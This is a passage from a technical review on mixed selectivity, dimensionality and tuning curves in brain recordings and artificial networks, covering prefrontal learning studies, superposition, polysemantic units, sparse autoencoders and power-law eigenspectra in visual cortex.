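High separability can therefore be a by-product of varied inputs and a large number of units. Cross-condition generalisation better indicated which variables this network used, since only the two trained dichotomies generalised significantly better than in a random arrangement. A variable that generalises in the brain may still have no use, because stimuli that look alike can also produce similar patterns of activity.

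Error trials give closer evidence that the brain uses the code, because they connect it to what the animal does. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons for flexible navigation decisions*, mice had to combine a sample cue with a later test cue to choose the rewarded direction, left or right. The correct direction depended on the combination in the same way as the match rule, so a linear readout could obtain it only from neurons that mixed the two cues nonlinearly. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, each neuron carried on average 86% less information about the correct direction when the mouse chose wrongly. The difference was smaller in the primary visual cortex.

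The comparison used trials with identical cues, so differences in the stimuli cannot explain the loss. Inattention is also unlikely to explain it, because the errors were scattered among correct trials and the mice completed both at similar speeds. But the mistake could have begun elsewhere in the brain and affected both the retrosplenial cortex and the choice. In that case, the mixed activity would predict the error without helping to cause it.

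Researchers would have to change neural activity and observe the effect on behaviour to settle the question. *Hierarchical Summary Statistics Encoding Across Primary Visual and Posterior Parietal Cortices* reports that in the mouse cortex, even neurons with no tuning of their own contributed to decoding the average and spread of a set of motion signals. The study treats this finding as correlational and recommends experiments that silence or disturb particular cells and connections.

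An experiment to test whether an animal needs the mixing would weaken only the interactions, because silencing a whole area would also remove the pure and linear signals. In the earlier example with directions a, b and s × ab, reducing s would impair a readout for the match rule but not readouts for A or B alone. If the brain relies on the mixed code, the animal should then fail at tasks that depend on a combination of variables but still manage those that depend on a single one. If it performed both equally well, it would have to be getting the combination from other neurons or computing it further downstream.

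## Allowing for training when judging dimensionality

Most prefrontal recordings described so far came from animals that already knew their task, so they can't show what the code was like during learning. For *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026), Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues recorded from two macaques, starting in the first session in which the animals met a new rule. Over about five weeks, activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex changed from a random mixture of variables to a lower-dimensional code that mainly reflected the rule.

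### Learning a rule from scratch

On each trial, a monkey saw a blue or green circle and then a square or a diamond. Blue followed by a square, or green followed by a diamond, predicted a reward, and the other two combinations predicted none. This exclusive-or rule has the same structure as the match rule, so neither colour nor shape alone predicted the reward. The shapes were also narrow or broad, but their width was irrelevant to the reward. The monkeys only had to keep their gaze fixed, but they increasingly looked away early on trials without a reward, a sign that they were learning the rule.

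Wójcik and colleagues recorded 376 neurons and divided the sessions into four learning stages. They compared the neurons' selectivity for colour, shape and the rule (the interaction of colour and shape) with two models. In the random model, each unit's three selectivities are independent draws from the same bell-shaped distribution. In the minimal model, units respond only to the rule. The table gives each model's values for a large, noise-free population that does not encode width.

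| Measure | Random model | Minimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained by separate curves for colour and shape | 67% | 0% |
| Variance explained by the rule | 33% | 100% |
| Mean accuracy over the 35 balanced dichotomies | 71% | 63% |
| Accuracy of a rule readout on held-out conditions | 50% | 100% |

A fall in dimensionality can make ordinary tuning curves fit worse. Every unit in the minimal model is a match unit, so plots of colour and shape alone would not show the one dimension that describes the whole population.

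In the first stage, the recorded selectivities were statistically indistinguishable from the random model, and linear readouts could decode colour, shape and the rule. The selectivities still fitted the random model in the second stage, then moved towards the minimal model in the third and fourth. By the fourth stage, colour, shape and width were decoded less accurately and mean accuracy over the 35 dichotomies had fallen, but decoding of the rule had not changed significantly.

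The first principal component's share of the variance between conditions rose from 47% to 58%, which is only part of the way to the minimal model. The average responses to four combinations of colour and shape can vary along at most three directions. If those directions hold all the variance, the participation ratio was between 2.3 and 2.8 in the first stage and between 1.9 and 2.4 in the last, so the late code was closer to two dimensions than to one.

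Because the rule always predicted the reward, the signal that remained after training might have been an expectation of reward. To check this, Wójcik and colleagues reanalysed older recordings from four monkeys that had learned to report whether two shapes matched. In that task, both answers earned a reward when correct, and activity still moved towards the minimal model after training.

The recordings also leave it unclear whether individual neurons lost their response to colour or the later samples included fewer neurons that had one. The researchers did not follow any neuron through learning. They advanced the electrodes by at least 62.5 micrometres before every session to reach new neurons, which adds up to at least a millimetre over one monkey's 17 sessions with this rule.

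### New colours for the same rule

A second experiment makes electrode depth an unlikely explanation. Wójcik and colleagues added pink and khaki circles, which had the same meanings as blue and green. In each pair, one colour meant that a square would bring the reward, and the other meant that a diamond would. Before the shape appeared, the activity could reflect a colour's meaning, its pair (old or new), and the interaction of the two. Only the meaning mattered, and the monkeys could not yet predict the reward.

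At first, the neurons responded mainly to whether the colour was old or new. In the second stage, their selectivities fitted the random model again, and in the third and fourth, the neurons moved towards selectivity for meaning alone. If deeper tissue simply had a less varied code, the random pattern should not have come back while the electrodes were still advancing.

The code for meaning also became more general. In the first stage, a neuron's preference between blue and green was not significantly correlated with its preference between pink and khaki (−0.15). By the last stage, the correlation was 0.37. Readouts trained on one pair of colours became better at classifying the other pair, until they did about as well as readouts trained and tested on the same pair. Ordinary decoding of meaning did not change, so it would not have revealed this increase in generalization.

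Selectivity generalised less well between colour pairs in single neurons than in the population. A neuron's selectivity for one pair correlated at 0.37 with its selectivity for the other, which explains only about 14% of the variance, although measurement noise accounts for some of the unexplained variance. Good generalisation by a population readout is therefore weak evidence that any one unit's tuning curve will apply to new stimuli.

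### Mixing that training adds

Training can increase the number of mixed units even as the population loses dimensions. Dang, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in Prefrontal Cortex after Training*, compared monkeys' prefrontal neurons before and after the animals learned to remember locations, shapes or both. Training modestly increased the proportion of neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity, but only in the location task. Remembering a location and a shape together did not make neurons mix shape with other variables more strongly.

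Dang and colleagues also found no evidence that nonlinear mixing predicted correct performance, whereas Rigotti and colleagues found lower dimensionality on error trials. Mixing and dimensionality are different quantities, since every unit in the minimal model is mixed but the population has only one dimension.

In mice, learning seems to have produced the mixing. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* compares the trained mice from the navigation task with four untrained mice that ran through the same maze and saw the same cues, but got a reward without having to choose a direction. The comparison tested whether vision alone could explain the mixing, for example if the first cue changed the response to the second. The researchers concluded that the mixed neurons emerged through learning.

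The mice had to combine two cues to choose correctly, so learning had to provide a usable signal for the combination. In the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, readouts could decode the combination from the first stage onward, and learning mostly weakened the other signals. Both results fit the idea that training favours the variables a task needs, including interactions.

Even mixed selectivity that looks random may partly result from training. In *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (2014), Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures. Models with fixed random connections explained only part of the mixed selectivity. A random network matched the data better after rewiring based on Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together.

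### Two tasks in the same people

Researchers at Brown University trained the same people on two tasks to test whether the prefrontal code also depends on the task. They recruited 94 participants and scanned the 20 who reached a high standard on both tasks and completed every session. In each task, participants sorted eight kinds of trial, defined by two pictures and a spoken word, into two categories.

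In the flat task, the categories followed the parity rule from the cube, although participants memorised the eight answers. In the hierarchical task, the word determined which of the two pictures mattered, as in the context-dependent rules. Participants needed 1,416 practice trials on average to learn the flat task and 409 for the hierarchical one. The scans followed this training and covered about 2,000 trials of each task.

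In the left lateral prefrontal cortex, the codes for the flat and hierarchical tasks differed little on overall measures. Readouts beat chance on 27 of the 35 balanced dichotomies in the flat task and 21 in the hierarchical task, with mean accuracies of 52.8% and 52.6%, respectively. The researchers describe both geometries as having intermediate dimensionality.

The arrangement of the conditions differed much more. In the hierarchical task, a readout for the spoken word reached 60.3% accuracy on held-out kinds of trial, but in the flat task it did no better than chance. The readout that generalised in the flat task was for response category, at 53.5%. Among hierarchical-task trials that shared a word, readouts could decode only the picture that mattered, whereas among flat-task trials that shared a response category, they could decode both pictures and the word. Across the two groups in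 each task, readouts beat chance on 14 of 70 dichotomies in the flat task and only two in the hierarchical task.

The stimuli also varied in features that were never relevant to the task. For example, some participants judged whether a spoken number was low or high, so it didn't matter whether the number was odd or even. Readouts of the prefrontal cortex could not separate any of the 35 dichotomies built from these irrelevant features. But during the flat task, readouts of the primary auditory cortex decoded the word's irrelevant feature about as well as its relevant one (57.0% and 56.5% in the left hemisphere).

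Above-chance readouts of 27 or 21 dichotomies do not establish any nonlinear mixing, because even the noiseless cube allows 31. The researchers therefore also tested dichotomies unrelated to any single feature or to the response category. In the flat task, these dichotomies are the three match rules. Accuracy was reliably above chance in the flat task (51.5%) but not in the hierarchical task (50.2%), and the difference between the tasks was not significant.

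A voxel pools many neurons, so opposite preferences for odd and even numbers could cancel. The neurons could therefore have encoded this feature even if it cannot be decoded from the scans. The scans also average over changes within a trial. Because scanning began after training, it cannot show whether learning produced the two geometries or the tasks evoked them from the start.

### The cost of firing

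One theory is that training might favour specialised units because neurons that mix variables use more energy. Firing rates cannot be negative, so a unit whose activity goes up and down with a variable needs a baseline high enough to keep its lowest response from falling below zero. A unit that mixes two independent variables needs a higher baseline, because both will sometimes push its activity down at once.

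Suppose one unit responds only to A and another only to B, each with a rate of 0 when its variable is absent and 2 when it is present. If energy is the average squared rate, each unit uses 2 and the pair uses 4. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes one unit encode the sum of A and B and the other their difference. Because rates can't be negative, the lowest rates each unit can have across the four conditions are 0, 1.4, 1.4 and 2.8. The pair then uses 6, which is 50% more. Rotation leaves the dimensionality and the possible readouts unchanged, so in this example minimising energy favours pure tuning curves but not a lower-dimensional population.

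Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*. If the factors are independent, the read-out weights have a fixed total size and the code is linear, then every unit in the code that uses the least energy responds to at most one factor. A later correction added the linearity requirement, because the proof fails without it. The counterexample splits each mixed axis between two units, one that fires for positive values and one for negative. No unit needs a raised baseline, and this mixed code uses half the energy of the best linear one. But splitting the original axes in the same way gives a pure code that uses the same energy, so in this case minimising energy does not favour either the mixed or the pure code.

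The evidence for nonlinear networks comes from simulations. Whittington and colleagues trained deep networks with penalties on activity and weights. When the input was a nonlinear function of the factors, early layers mixed the factors and later layers separated them.

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) show in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that separate units can represent separate factors even when the factors are statistically dependent, as long as their extreme values occur in every combination. If A and B are never both at their lowest, a unit that adds them needs a smaller baseline, and mixing can then use less energy than keeping them separate.

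This may explain a disagreement about grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced locations. In one experiment, rewards stayed in the same places all day, and the cells' firing locations shifted towards them. In another, rats sometimes searched for randomly scattered rewards and sometimes went to fixed ones, and the cells kept a purely spatial code. When Dorrell and colleagues simulated both situations, the network's units stayed separate until every room had fixed rewards. On this account, a unit's tuning depends on all the situations an animal encounters, including less common ones.

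Fusi and colleagues favour random mixing because it lets a readout learn many possible rules, whereas under the energy theory the best code uses the least energy to produce outputs that are already known. Whittington and colleagues suggest that random mixing may occur when overtrained animals face only a few kinds of trial, because the animals can treat each kind as a familiar case. The colour–shape experiment is evidence against this, since it had eight kinds of trial and random mixing was greatest at the start of training.

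Wójcik and colleagues derived their minimal model from a penalty on firing. They also trained networks of 400 units to predict the reward. After training with a heavy penalty on activity, the units responded only to the rule. Without a penalty, they kept responding to a random mixture of signals. Because the networks received the rule as an input, the results show which signals a penalty on firing would preserve, but not how a circuit computes an exclusive-or.

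The two theories could apply at different times. Random mixing is useful while an animal is still looking for the rule, and keeping firing low matters more once the animal has found it. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that a high-dimensional code may persist in animals that have to switch between conflicting tasks. Training monkeys on several rules for the same colours and shapes would test this. Each rule should end up with its own units if keeping firing low matters most, but the random mixture should remain if flexibility matters most.

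### Comparing stages and tasks

A researcher who reports a unit's tuning should also record how many sessions the animal has had, how well it performs and when its rule or stimuli last changed. Recent changes matter even for experienced animals, since two new colours brought back random mixing in monkeys that had already learned the rule. Comparisons between stages of training also need similar numbers of neurons and trials, because both affect estimates of dimensionality.

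The stimuli should vary in at least one way that does not matter to the task, such as the width of the shapes or whether a number is odd. If every variable is relevant, a researcher cannot see what the population has stopped encoding. The relevant variables serve as a control for recording quality. If decoding of width falls while decoding of the rule holds steady, the loss is selective, but if both fall, the later recordings may be noisier.

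Training also changes behaviour, and unmeasured behaviour can make pure units look mixed. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal keeping track of three objects whose positions were correlated. Each unit encoded only one object, but an experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have classified the units encoding the third as mixed. Similarly, if monkeys learn to look away before unrewarded outcomes, a neuron that responds only to eye movements could appear selective for the rule. Researchers should therefore include eye movements, running speed and similar measures in the model at every stage.

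Before applying a tuning description to another stage or task, a researcher should test its predictions there without refitting it, and compare the score with the new data's noise ceiling. If the electrodes still record the same neurons, the researcher can do this for each unit. With a new sample, the researcher can compare only the distribution of scores, and a similar distribution does not show that any one neuron kept its tuning.

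## Describing polysemantic units in artificial networks

In an artificial network, a researcher can read every unit without noise and show it any input, so a tuning fit doesn't have to account for lost neurons or trial-to-trial variation. Many units are still hard to describe briefly. The inputs that excite a unit most can have several explanations. The network's features may lie in directions that don't align with individual units, there may be more features than units, or the unit may respond to a combination of features.

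### Three explanations for the same pictures

The pictures that most excite a unit might all show dogs in snow. Researchers commonly model a layer's activity as a sum of feature directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "contains a dog", and its direction specifies how much the feature changes each unit's activity.

If a layer has two units and represents two features, dogs and snow, the dog direction might be (0.71, 0.71) and the snow direction (0.71, −0.71). These directions are perpendicular to each other but lie 45 degrees from the unit axes. If the layer also represents pianos, three directions have to share two dimensions, which is called superposition. They can lie 120 degrees apart, with dogs at (0.5, 0.87), snow at (0.5, −0.87) and pianos at (−1, 0). Finally, a unit may respond only when a dog and snow appear together.

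| Explanation | Unit's response to a dog | To snow | To both | Readout along the dog direction, given only snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated features | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Superposition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Conjunction | 0 | 0 | 1 | not applicable |

Pictures of dogs in snow evoke the strongest response in every row. Responses to pictures of a dog alone and snow alone distinguish the conjunction unit from the other two, because a sum of separate tuning curves fits those two perfectly but does not fit the conjunction unit.

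To tell whether features are rotated or in superposition, a researcher has to look at the whole layer. Each feature's direction can be estimated by subtracting the layer's average activity without the feature from its average activity with it. If the features are only rotated, their directions are perpendicular, so a readout along one ignores the others, and a single rotation of the layer would make each unit respond to one feature. In superposition, the directions overlap, so the readout picks up interference from other features that no rotation can remove. The test pictures need to include dogs without snow and snow without dogs. If most of the dogs stand in snow, the estimated dog direction will contain some of the snow direction, and perpendicular features will seem to overlap.

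A tuning fit can be poor with or without superposition. If pianos appear as often as dogs and snow, tuning curves for dogs and snow explain only a third of the superposed unit's variance, which looks like a missing dimension. A unit in a rotated layer with many features can give the same result.

Superposition can also look like nonlinear mixing. Many networks apply a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The superposed unit then outputs 0.5 for a dog alone and 0 for a dog with a piano, so the piano changes the effect of the dog. Fitting the unit's input before the ReLU removes this interaction. It would also remove a conjunction that the unit creates with its own threshold, so this check shows where the interaction arises but not whether later layers use it.

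Some units only look polysemantic because the observer has missed what their inputs share. For example, a unit that responds to river banks and to banks that lend money may be responding to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines this problem in language models with a 2×2 design that separates shared word form from shared meaning. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) argues that a unit may be easier to interpret at lower activations, so its strongest responses can also mislead.

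### How sparse features share dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks that compress many features into fewer dimensions. In their survey of superposition, Shi and colleagues explain why this compression works when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. Their smallest case has two features in one dimension, such as a dog that raises a unit's activity by 1 and a piano that lowers it by 1. One readout detects dogs by keeping only positive values, and another detects pianos by keeping only negative values. Both readouts fail only when a dog and a piano appear together, because their effects cancel.

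If each feature appears independently in 10% of pictures, each readout explains 89% of its feature's variance. If each appears in 1% of pictures, each readout explains 99%. A weighted value with no threshold explains only half of the variance, however rare the features are.

The gap is wider in a larger layer. If the features are uncorrelated, the shares of their variance that the best weighted sums explain add up to at most the number of units. With a thousand features in 100 units, the average share is therefore at most 10%. But if the thousand directions are random and each picture contains two of the features, a threshold of 0.5 detects almost every occurrence of a feature, with roughly one false alarm for every ten correct detections.

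Features may also share dimensions because they are related. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish this structural interference from incidental interference, in which unrelated features that rarely occur together share space. In their example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, while heads and tails lie at opposite ends of a third axis. The days of the week may similarly share a subspace because they form a cycle. A low-dimensional tuning description suits related features, since a list of seven separate directions would leave out the order of the days.

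### Polysemantic units in layers with spare capacity

A layer can have polysemantic units even if it has enough units for every feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a case where a layer has as many features as units, but the feature directions do not line up with the unit axes. If no step in the network treats those axes differently from other directions, we have no reason to expect alignment. ReLU does treat them differently, because it acts on each unit separately. Even so, networks often learn features that are not aligned with single units, according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022).

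A unit can also come to represent two features by chance. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises work by Lecomte and colleagues, who showed mathematically that random starting weights produce this overlap even when there are more units than features. They attribute this incidental polysemanticity to training factors such as noise and regularisation, which penalises large weights or activity.

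Features can often share units by chance. In a simplified case where each of 100 features is assigned at random to one of 200 units, about 39 features will share a unit with another feature, although more than half of the units will remain empty. If chance explains the sharing, retraining the network from different starting weights should pair different features. Chance is an unlikely cause if the same two features share a unit every time.

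### Why the participation ratio does not count features

Rotating a layer's activity changes every unit's tuning but not the covariance eigenvalues, so the participation ratio stays the same. The participation ratio also cannot exceed the number of units. The table shows both properties for a layer of 100 units whose features are independent and have equal variance.

| Features | Directions | Participation ratio | Share of a typical unit's variance due to its ten strongest features |
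|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one unit each | 100 | 100% |
| 100 | perpendicular, randomly rotated | 100 | 44% |
| 1,000 | random | 91 | 8% |
| 10,000 | random | 99 | 1% |

The first two layers have the same participation ratio, but all the units in one are pure and all the units in the other are mixed. The layer with a thousand features has a slightly lower ratio than the layers with a hundred. For random feature directions, the reciprocal of the ratio is approximately 1/(number of features) + 1/(number of units), so once features greatly outnumber units, adding more features barely changes the ratio.

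The last column shows how well each unit is described by the ten features that affect it most. This description works for pure units, but it misses more than half of the variance after a rotation and nearly all of it in heavy superposition. It fails in these cases even though every unit in the table is an exact sum of feature effects, with no nonlinear mixing.

Another measure divides the dimensions among the features. Ivanov and colleagues use a formula from *Toy Models of Superposition*:

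Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The result is 1 if no other feature overlaps with it. In the example with the games, rock, paper and scissors get two-thirds of a dimension each, and heads and tails get half each, for a total of three. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) likewise finds that the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions. This measure can show that five features share three dimensions, but a researcher has to know the feature directions before calculating it.

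### Single units compared with directions

*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) defines a tuning dimension as a stimulus attribute that accounts for much of the variance in a group of units' responses. To find these dimensions automatically, the method records a layer's responses to many images, extracts a set of directions from them, and generates pictures that show what changes along each direction.

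They first tested it on 28 artificial edge filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase. Principal component analysis missed angle, whereas independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which activity is statistically independent, recovered all three attributes. With 16 components, the independent directions also matched all seven attributes they expected in each of the first two layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. However, they judged the matches by looking at the pictures and acknowledge the risk of seeing what they expected.

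*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025) compares single units with principal components in AlexNet. In the first fully connected layer, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance, while the same share required the 2,782 most variable units. In most layers, removing the top components also impaired classification more than removing the top units.

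These two tests favour principal components by design, because removing the directions with the most variance takes more activity out of the layer than removing the same number of units. In a less one-sided study, 22 people saw a series of pictures along a component or a unit, once in order and once shuffled, and had to pick the ordered version. They were more accurate for components, on average, in every layer.

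The principal components of a network's activations may not match its features. The components are perpendicular, so they cannot all match features whose directions overlap. They can also fail to match perpendicular features when several have equal variance, because any rotation of those features accounts for the variance equally well.

Other methods look for directions specific to what a unit's top images share. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) sorted those images into clusters and found that the layer's activity for a cluster was much more similar to the cluster's direction than to the unit's axis. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested such directions with people. For each unit, they took the 300 images that excited it most, extracted ten non-negative directions from the layer's activity, and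 kept the one that was most often strongest.

Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit or direction and nine that did not, and then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. The second nine came from similar categories, which made it harder to guess from the category. In ResNet50, people were right 85.1% of the time for directions and 76.2% for units. In VGG16, an older network, the figures were 81.5% and 77.1%.

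The directions in ResNet50 were also spread over more units, with an alignment score of 0.40 compared with 0.45 in VGG16. Colin and colleagues interpret this as greater superposition. But the score would also fall if the features were perpendicular to one another and rotated away from the units, so either could explain the difference.

### Random directions

A coherent set of top images is weak evidence that a direction in activity space is special. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated single units and those that scored highest along random combinations of units. Both kinds of set looked meaningful in a handwritten-digit network and in AlexNet. They concluded that the information lies in the activity space as a whole rather than in individual units. The sets for random directions may look meaningful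 because inputs that score highest along any direction tend to produce similar activity across the layer, and similar activity often comes from similar inputs.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the apparent meaning of a unit in BERT, an early language model, in one dataset could fail to hold in another. They attribute this partly to each dataset covering only a narrow range of possible sentences, and recommend using several datasets.

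A stricter criterion does distinguish unit axes from random directions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counted how many labelled visual concepts had a matching unit. The count fell by 80% after a random rotation of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. People can thus find something in common among the top images for a random direction even if the direction matches no particular concept well.

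### Unit axes shared by different networks

If the axes defined by individual units were arbitrary, two networks trained separately might represent the same information with completely different tuning curves. Similarity measures that ignore rotation cannot test this, so *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) matches individual units across networks by the similarity of their tuning. When the networks differ in size, a unit can divide its match among several partners, but every unit in both networks must be fully matched. This prevents a large network from scoring well just because it contains a close match for almost any unit.

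They then rotated one network's activity gradually towards a random set of axes. The match worsened steadily in both early and late layers, whereas the arbitrary-axis hypothesis predicts no change on average. The result held across different random starting weights, two architectures, and different training image sets. The networks' tuning curves were far from identical, but were more alike than an arbitrary rotation would predict.

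Khosla and Williams suggest that ReLU may favour particular axes. The evidence for shared axes comes from image classifiers, so it may not apply to every layer of a language model.

An axis shared by two networks may still be polysemantic, since both networks could mix the same features in the same way. Khosla and Williams note that most hidden units have no obvious meaning, although they matter for performance. Matching units across networks measures how reproducible a tuning curve is, whether or not anyone can describe it in words.

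### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activity using many more directions than the layer has units, with only a few active for any input. Its encoder converts the activity into a strength for each direction, and its decoder adds the scaled directions together to reconstruct the activity. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of too many directions. Unlike principal components, the directions can outnumber the units and need not be orthogonal, so the method could in principle recover features in superposition.

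Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million directions on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model. One direction responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active per token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the directions were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The researchers choose the number of directions, so that number, like the participation ratio, is not a count of the model's features.

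Later work has questioned whether an autoencoder that reconstructs its data well has found the correct directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9%, so the method can work under favourable conditions.

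Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models, but forced each decoder direction to stay close to its random starting point. The restricted versions scored nearly as well as fully trained ones.

| Measure | Fully trained | Held near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
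| Targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Close" here means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, or an angle of up to 37 degrees, which is a tight limit in a space with thousands of dimensions. One of the autoencoders had 73,728 directions in a layer of 2,304 units. If the directions and the true features were spread evenly, the nearest starting direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09 to a given feature, and moving it 37 degrees closer would raise this to about 0.67. Real activity is less evenly spread, so the match could be better, but the scores clearly do not require accurate feature directions. Fully trained autoencoders may still find more, but these measures would barely reflect it.

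The directions themselves can also be polysemantic. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows theoretically that this can happen when features often occur together, even if they are not positively correlated. An autoencoder trained on many pictures of dogs in snow could therefore merge the dog and snow features into one direction, and the images that activate it most would make it look like a conjunction. Testing the direction on dogs without snow and snow without dogs would show whether it responds only to the combination or to either feature alone.

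## Checking what a low-dimensional summary leaves out

A low-dimensional summary can explain most of the variance in a population's activity and still miss signals that an animal or a network uses. The table lists what four common summaries leave out.

| Summary | What it does not show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning fit over a few dimensions | Effects of variables outside the fit, and interactions that the fitted function cannot represent | The match unit's curves for A and B are both flat |
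| Leading principal components | Signals with little variance | Three components can hold 88% of the variance in the eight-condition design and still permit no context-dependent rule |
| Matrix of pairwise dissimilarities | Which units carry a distinction, and most of what lies along weak directions | Rotating a network's activity changes every unit's tuning but none of the distances |
| Single dimensionality number | Which variables the directions encode | Three main effects and three pairwise interactions both give a participation ratio of 3 |

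### Many sets of tuning curves, one geometry

If fᵢ lists every unit's average response to stimulus i, the distance between the responses to two stimuli is

dᵢⱼ = ‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖.

A full set of tuning curves determines the whole matrix of dissimilarities between population responses. The tuning curves can't be recovered from the matrix, because rotating the responses in activity space changes the tuning curves but not the distances.

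Suppose the responses to two stimuli differ by 10 spikes in one unit of a population and not at all in the other 99. In a second population, the responses differ by one spike in each of 100 units. The Euclidean distance between the two responses is 10 in both populations. If each unit has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 spikes, the best linear readout tells the stimuli apart on 84% of trials in either population.

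Kriegeskorte and Wei show that the distances between population responses determine how well a readout can separate the stimuli, provided the noise is equal in all directions. If it isn't, researchers can rescale the distances by the noise covariance. But they can't tell from the distances whether one unit carries the distinction or a hundred do, which matters if they record or silence only some of the units. Suppose the responses to two stimuli are a distance of 10 apart. In a random half of the units, that distance will be either 10 or zero if one unit carries the distinction, and about 7 if a hundred units carry it equally.

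In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) measures this property by randomly splitting a representation's units into two halves, calculating a dissimilarity matrix from each half and correlating the two matrices. One representation scored 0.903. After Raju rotated it onto its principal components, the score fell to nearly zero, although a standard similarity measure still rated the two versions as identical. A low score means that an analysis of some of the units may not hold for the rest, but it is not a defect in itself. DINOv2, an image network that transfers well to new tasks, scored in the bottom quarter of 170 models on five of six datasets.

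### Weak directions in the visual cortex

Researchers often keep the leading principal components and treat the rest as noise. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in mice. They recorded about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex while showing each of 2,800 natural images twice. They then computed principal components from the responses to one showing and measured how much of the activity along each component recurred in the other.

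The reliable variance along the nth direction was roughly proportional to 1/n. Removing the corresponding statistical structure from the images did not eliminate this pattern, so it was not simply a product of the stimuli. A spectrum of exactly 1/n over 10,000 directions puts 53% of the variance in the first hundred and almost a quarter beyond the first thousand. Its participation ratio is 58, but the same law over a million directions gives 126. A single measure of dimensionality would therefore depend on the size of the recording as well as the neural code.

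Stringer and colleagues argue that a 1/n eigenspectrum is a compromise. A flatter spectrum would carry more information, but very similar images would then evoke very different responses. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar slope in macaques, though it used only 166 neurons.

In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Pospisil and Pillow (2024) found that this method is biased because noise tilts the estimated directions away from those with the most signal. Suppose the signal has a variance of 4 along one direction and 1 along another, and noise tilts both estimated directions by 30 degrees. The measured variances are then 3.25 and 1.75, so the spectrum looks flatter than it is.

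Pospisil and Pillow reanalysed the mouse data with a method that avoids estimating the directions. The spectrum fell slowly at first and then about 20% more steeply than 1/n. At that slope, variance falls by a factor of 250 from the tenth direction to the thousandth, compared with 100 for 1/n. In the published version of their paper (2025), they describe the code as substantially lower-dimensional than earlier work suggested. But the ten leading directions held only about 30% of the variance, so a ten-dimensional summary would leave out most of the signal.

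In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) used brain scans of people who each viewed thousands of natural scenes. They estimated directions from some images and tested them on others, which also checks that the signal generalises to new images. Reliable variance followed a power law over nearly four orders of magnitude in rank. Most of the later directions were too weak to detect individually, so the researchers averaged neighbouring ones. When they shuffled the image labels, the estimates averaged zero.

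Many of these directions were shared between people. Gauthaman and colleagues compared responses to 766 images that all participants had seen. Matching brains by anatomy revealed only about ten shared dimensions, but rotating one person's activity to match another's revealed shared signal across more than a hundred. A frontal region outside the visual system had a spectrum with a similar shape but about a tenth of the amplitude, so a power law alone does not show that a region has a visual code.

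Comparing dissimilarity matrices, the conventional method, would have missed most of this. Gauthaman and colleagues found that it responds to only a handful of dimensions. This is because high-variance directions dominate the distances. If activity along each direction is independent and normally distributed, each direction contributes to the variation in squared distances in proportion to the square of its variance. If the variance of the nth direction is also proportional to 1/n, the first ten directions account for 94% of the variation in squared distances but only 30% of the variance in activity.

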